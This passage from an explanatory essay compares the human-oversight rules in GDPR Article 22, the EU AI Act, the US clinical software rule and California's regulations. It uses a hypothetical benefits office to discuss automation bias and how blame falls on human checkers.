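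The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the score to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA maintained that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the judges noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that they also saw a risk that applicants could lose the protection of Article 22 if the score were treated as mere preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision.

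The ruling focuses on how much the human contributes, but whether a bank refuses low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" is an imperfect measure of that. A bank that investigated every applicant and found nearly every low score justified would have the same refusal rate as one that never investigated. The refusal rate, like an adviser's approval rate, would be less informative to a court than what the bank did with scores known to be wrong.

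Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to the office's letters, because they contain advice, not decisions. It would apply if the office used the same system to stop someone's payments. A claimant who takes a job because of a wrong letter may lose just as much money, but she made the decision herself.

### Duties to oversee

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the European Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

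The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
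- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the Act applied to version B, an adviser with 40 letters queued and time to read only 12 would have the authority to stop a letter, but the office would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

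None of this generally requires a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers find the same cases difficult. Working separately stops one from copying the other, but the same lookalike may still fool both.

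The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas can lead to an arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the second reviewer where a mistake does the most harm.

### When the duties start, and which chatbots they miss

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

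Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a benefits office in the EU installed such a system in early 2027 and didn't change its design, claimants might wait more than three years for the oversight the Act requires.

A weaker duty already applies to AI systems of every kind: providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff. Since July 2026, the Act has stated explicitly that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. An employer can therefore comply even if some of its advisers still can't judge the letters they approve. The claimant in version C isn't on the staff, so the office owes her no training.

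Most everyday chatbots fall outside Articles 14 and 26, because telling a tenant about notice periods, drafting an email or suggesting a recipe is not a listed high-risk use. The tenant has no duties as a deployer either, since the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have generally required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not help them spot a wrong answer.

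A system's classification depends more on its purpose than on its technology. An employer that uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants is putting it to a listed use and can take on a provider's duties as well. Version C is a borderline case. A chatbot that explains the benefit rules in general is probably not high-risk, while a system that assesses whether a particular claimant qualifies probably is. A claimant who describes her own job and asks about her own payments wants something in between. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines for classifying systems. The final version may settle some of these cases.

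### Software that a clinician can check

The American rule that keeps some clinical software out of device regulation, and so makes premise 2 (that the user can tell good outputs from bad ones) a legal test, has four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
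3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program might recommend antibiotics for hospital patients with pneumonia, list the allergies and kidney results it took into account, quote the relevant guideline and point out any missing information. A doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree with it, so the program is not a medical device. If it displayed only the name of a drug, it would fail the fourth condition and become a device. A version for patients would fail the third condition. Software that marks possible tumours on an X-ray fails the first, however well the radiologist can judge the marks.

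The current FDA guidance, from January 2026, is more lenient than the version it replaced. The agency previously treated software that offered a single recommendation as a device. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That is reasonable when there really is only one good option, but a doctor who sees a single answer has less to compare it with. Software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, still counts as a device because the doctor may not have time to review its basis.

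The fourth condition is about what the software makes possible, so its legal status stays the same even if no doctor ever opens the explanation. The rule covers premise 2 but not premise 3, that the user does check. Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing, as they did in the experiment with articles on threatened animals, so a feature that helps software qualify for the exclusion could make some users less critical.

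### California's three conditions

California's regulations say more about what the checker must do. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business avoids these rules if a human is involved in the decision, and the person counts as involved only if they:

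- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A letting company might use software to score applications for flats. An employee who sees only the word "reject", and not the application, fails the second condition even if they can overrule the software, while one who studies every application but can't change the outcome fails the third. In either case the company must tell applicants about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it was used and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

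The four laws overlap most on authority and least on what the checker has to examine:

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | US clinical software rule | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence, under the guidelines | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits | That of a health professional | How to interpret and use the output |
| Examination of the case | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Correct interpretation of the output | Must be possible, but need not happen | The output and other relevant information |
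| Authority to refuse | Yes, under the guidelines | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Minimum detection rate | None | None | None | None |

An adviser could know the rules, read every letter, have full authority to refuse any of them and still catch only 5 of the month's 30 serious errors. None of these tests requires organisations to measure and publish the share of serious errors their checkers catch. A regulator could require that, although it would have trouble setting one minimum rate for loans, X-rays and job applications.

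### Can supervision protect better than approval?

Article 22 appears to call for a human in the loop, without whose consent nothing happens, while Article 14 mostly describes a human on the loop. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better. As worded, Article 22 requires only that a human take part in the decision, and an employee who approves everything unread meets that requirement. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the overseer must be prepared for the task and able to intervene.

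The benefits office example gives the same result if the adviser in version A reads nothing and the one in version B reads carefully, but that compares a careless approver with a careful overseer. If both are equally careful, version A protects claimants at least as well, and better when the adviser is ill or the queue is too long, because unread letters wait. The argument shows that a formal approval requirement can be worthless, but it gives no reason to prefer a veto to an approval requirement that the law also expects to be effective.

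Article 22 is also stronger in practice than its wording suggests. Under the authorities' guidelines, token involvement is not enough, and the CJEU looked at how heavily banks relied on the score. The AI Act does not always rely on a veto. It requires two approvals for biometric identification, presumably to avoid depending on someone to step in after a false match has already led to action.

Article 22 already applies, and where it requires safeguards, people affected by a decision can themselves ask for a human to intervene. Article 14 gives its powers to the overseer, who usually works for the deployer, so a rejected loan applicant can't use them to stop the system.

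The AI Act and the GDPR can apply to the same decision, and complying with one does not guarantee complying with the other. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the score. If the officers still followed the score in almost every case, the CJEU's reasoning could apply.

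### A law that names a bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in its legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. The Act does not mention the opposite tendency, in which people distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and how the organisation treats someone who makes a mistake, all of which can affect the bias. They argue that Article 26's requirement of competence and training should be read to cover awareness of this bias, which would give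 deployers a share of the duty. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

Awareness may also achieve little. A provider could display a notice that users tend to over-rely on AI and claim to have complied, even if overseers soon stopped reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a measure that fails to make people aware should not count. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the duty can change with the evidence.

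A provider could also overcorrect by designing screens that make overseers suspicious. They might then reject more correct outputs, and the Act does not mention a bias toward rejecting them. At the benefits office, a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 15% would delay correct advice to another 97 people a month.

Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias. The adviser may have read the letter carefully and misjudged it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and when people made their decisions. Timestamps would be strong evidence that an adviser hadn't read the letters if they showed 40 approvals in four minutes, but would prove very little if the adviser had spent five minutes on the wrongly approved letter.

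A court may not know what the right decision was. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, an AI system selects people for job interviews, and its provider treats the selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the test, though inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. A court would have to decide whether the system was wrong before it could find that the overseer deferred too much to it.

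Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a gap in the definition of high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only reviews an assessment a human has already completed. People can over-rely on such a system too, but Article 14 then no longer applies, and no authority reviews the provider's conclusion in advance. The gap is limited, since a system that profiles people always remains high-risk, and the provider must document its reasoning and register the system, duties that the 2026 amendments simplified but kept. Still, the AI Act allows providers to make an argument similar to one the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA, that the score only prepared a decision and so fell outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

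### Answerable for errors they could not prevent

Rules that require a human checker also create someone to blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Much of the blame still fell on them.

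Ben Green extended the criticism to governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 study of 41 policies. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and the later experiment with planted commands supports this. The promise of oversight also makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose it to the staff who use it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its staff can oversee it, before submitting the plan for democratic approval.

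The benefits office example supports the objection. An adviser who reads every letter and catches 60% of the errors will still miss 12 a month. If the office disciplined the adviser for each one, it would be punishing a failure rate that it could have measured in advance. In an opinion piece, *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) adds that the systems penalise the person who can override them. This could plausibly happen at the benefits office, because a manager notices a delayed letter the same day, while a claimant's debt may take a year to appear.

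The AI Act places the main burden of oversight on providers and deployers rather than on individual overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider who breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine. But Articles 14 and 26 don't stop an employer from disciplining an adviser who misses an error. Other rules make the checker personally answerable, and lawyers have been sanctioned under them for citing invented cases. Those sanctions are easier to defend, because a lawyer can usually discover in minutes that a case is invented.

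The best reply to Elish and Green is that somebody must still have the authority to refuse. If an adviser recognises that a letter is wrong but can't stop it, the claimant still receives it. Removing the adviser because they miss 12 errors would also let through the 18 they catch. Elish and Green object to treating the authority to refuse as proof that the person could have prevented every failure, but neither argument requires an organisation to take that authority away.

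An organisation could hold the adviser responsible for approving a letter unread when there was time to read it, and the office responsible for letters that nobody had time to read and for errors that a competent adviser would probably miss. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that responsibility requires knowledge and self-control as well as the power to act. The organisation would need to record each adviser's workload and protect advisers who refuse letters in good faith.

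The claimant in version C has the authority to ignore the chatbot's answer. But she has no employer to train her, limit her workload or share the blame, and if her chatbot is not high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone else to oversee it. If the office then treats her decision to take the job as her own mistake, she becomes the crumple zone and takes the blame for the chatbot's answer.
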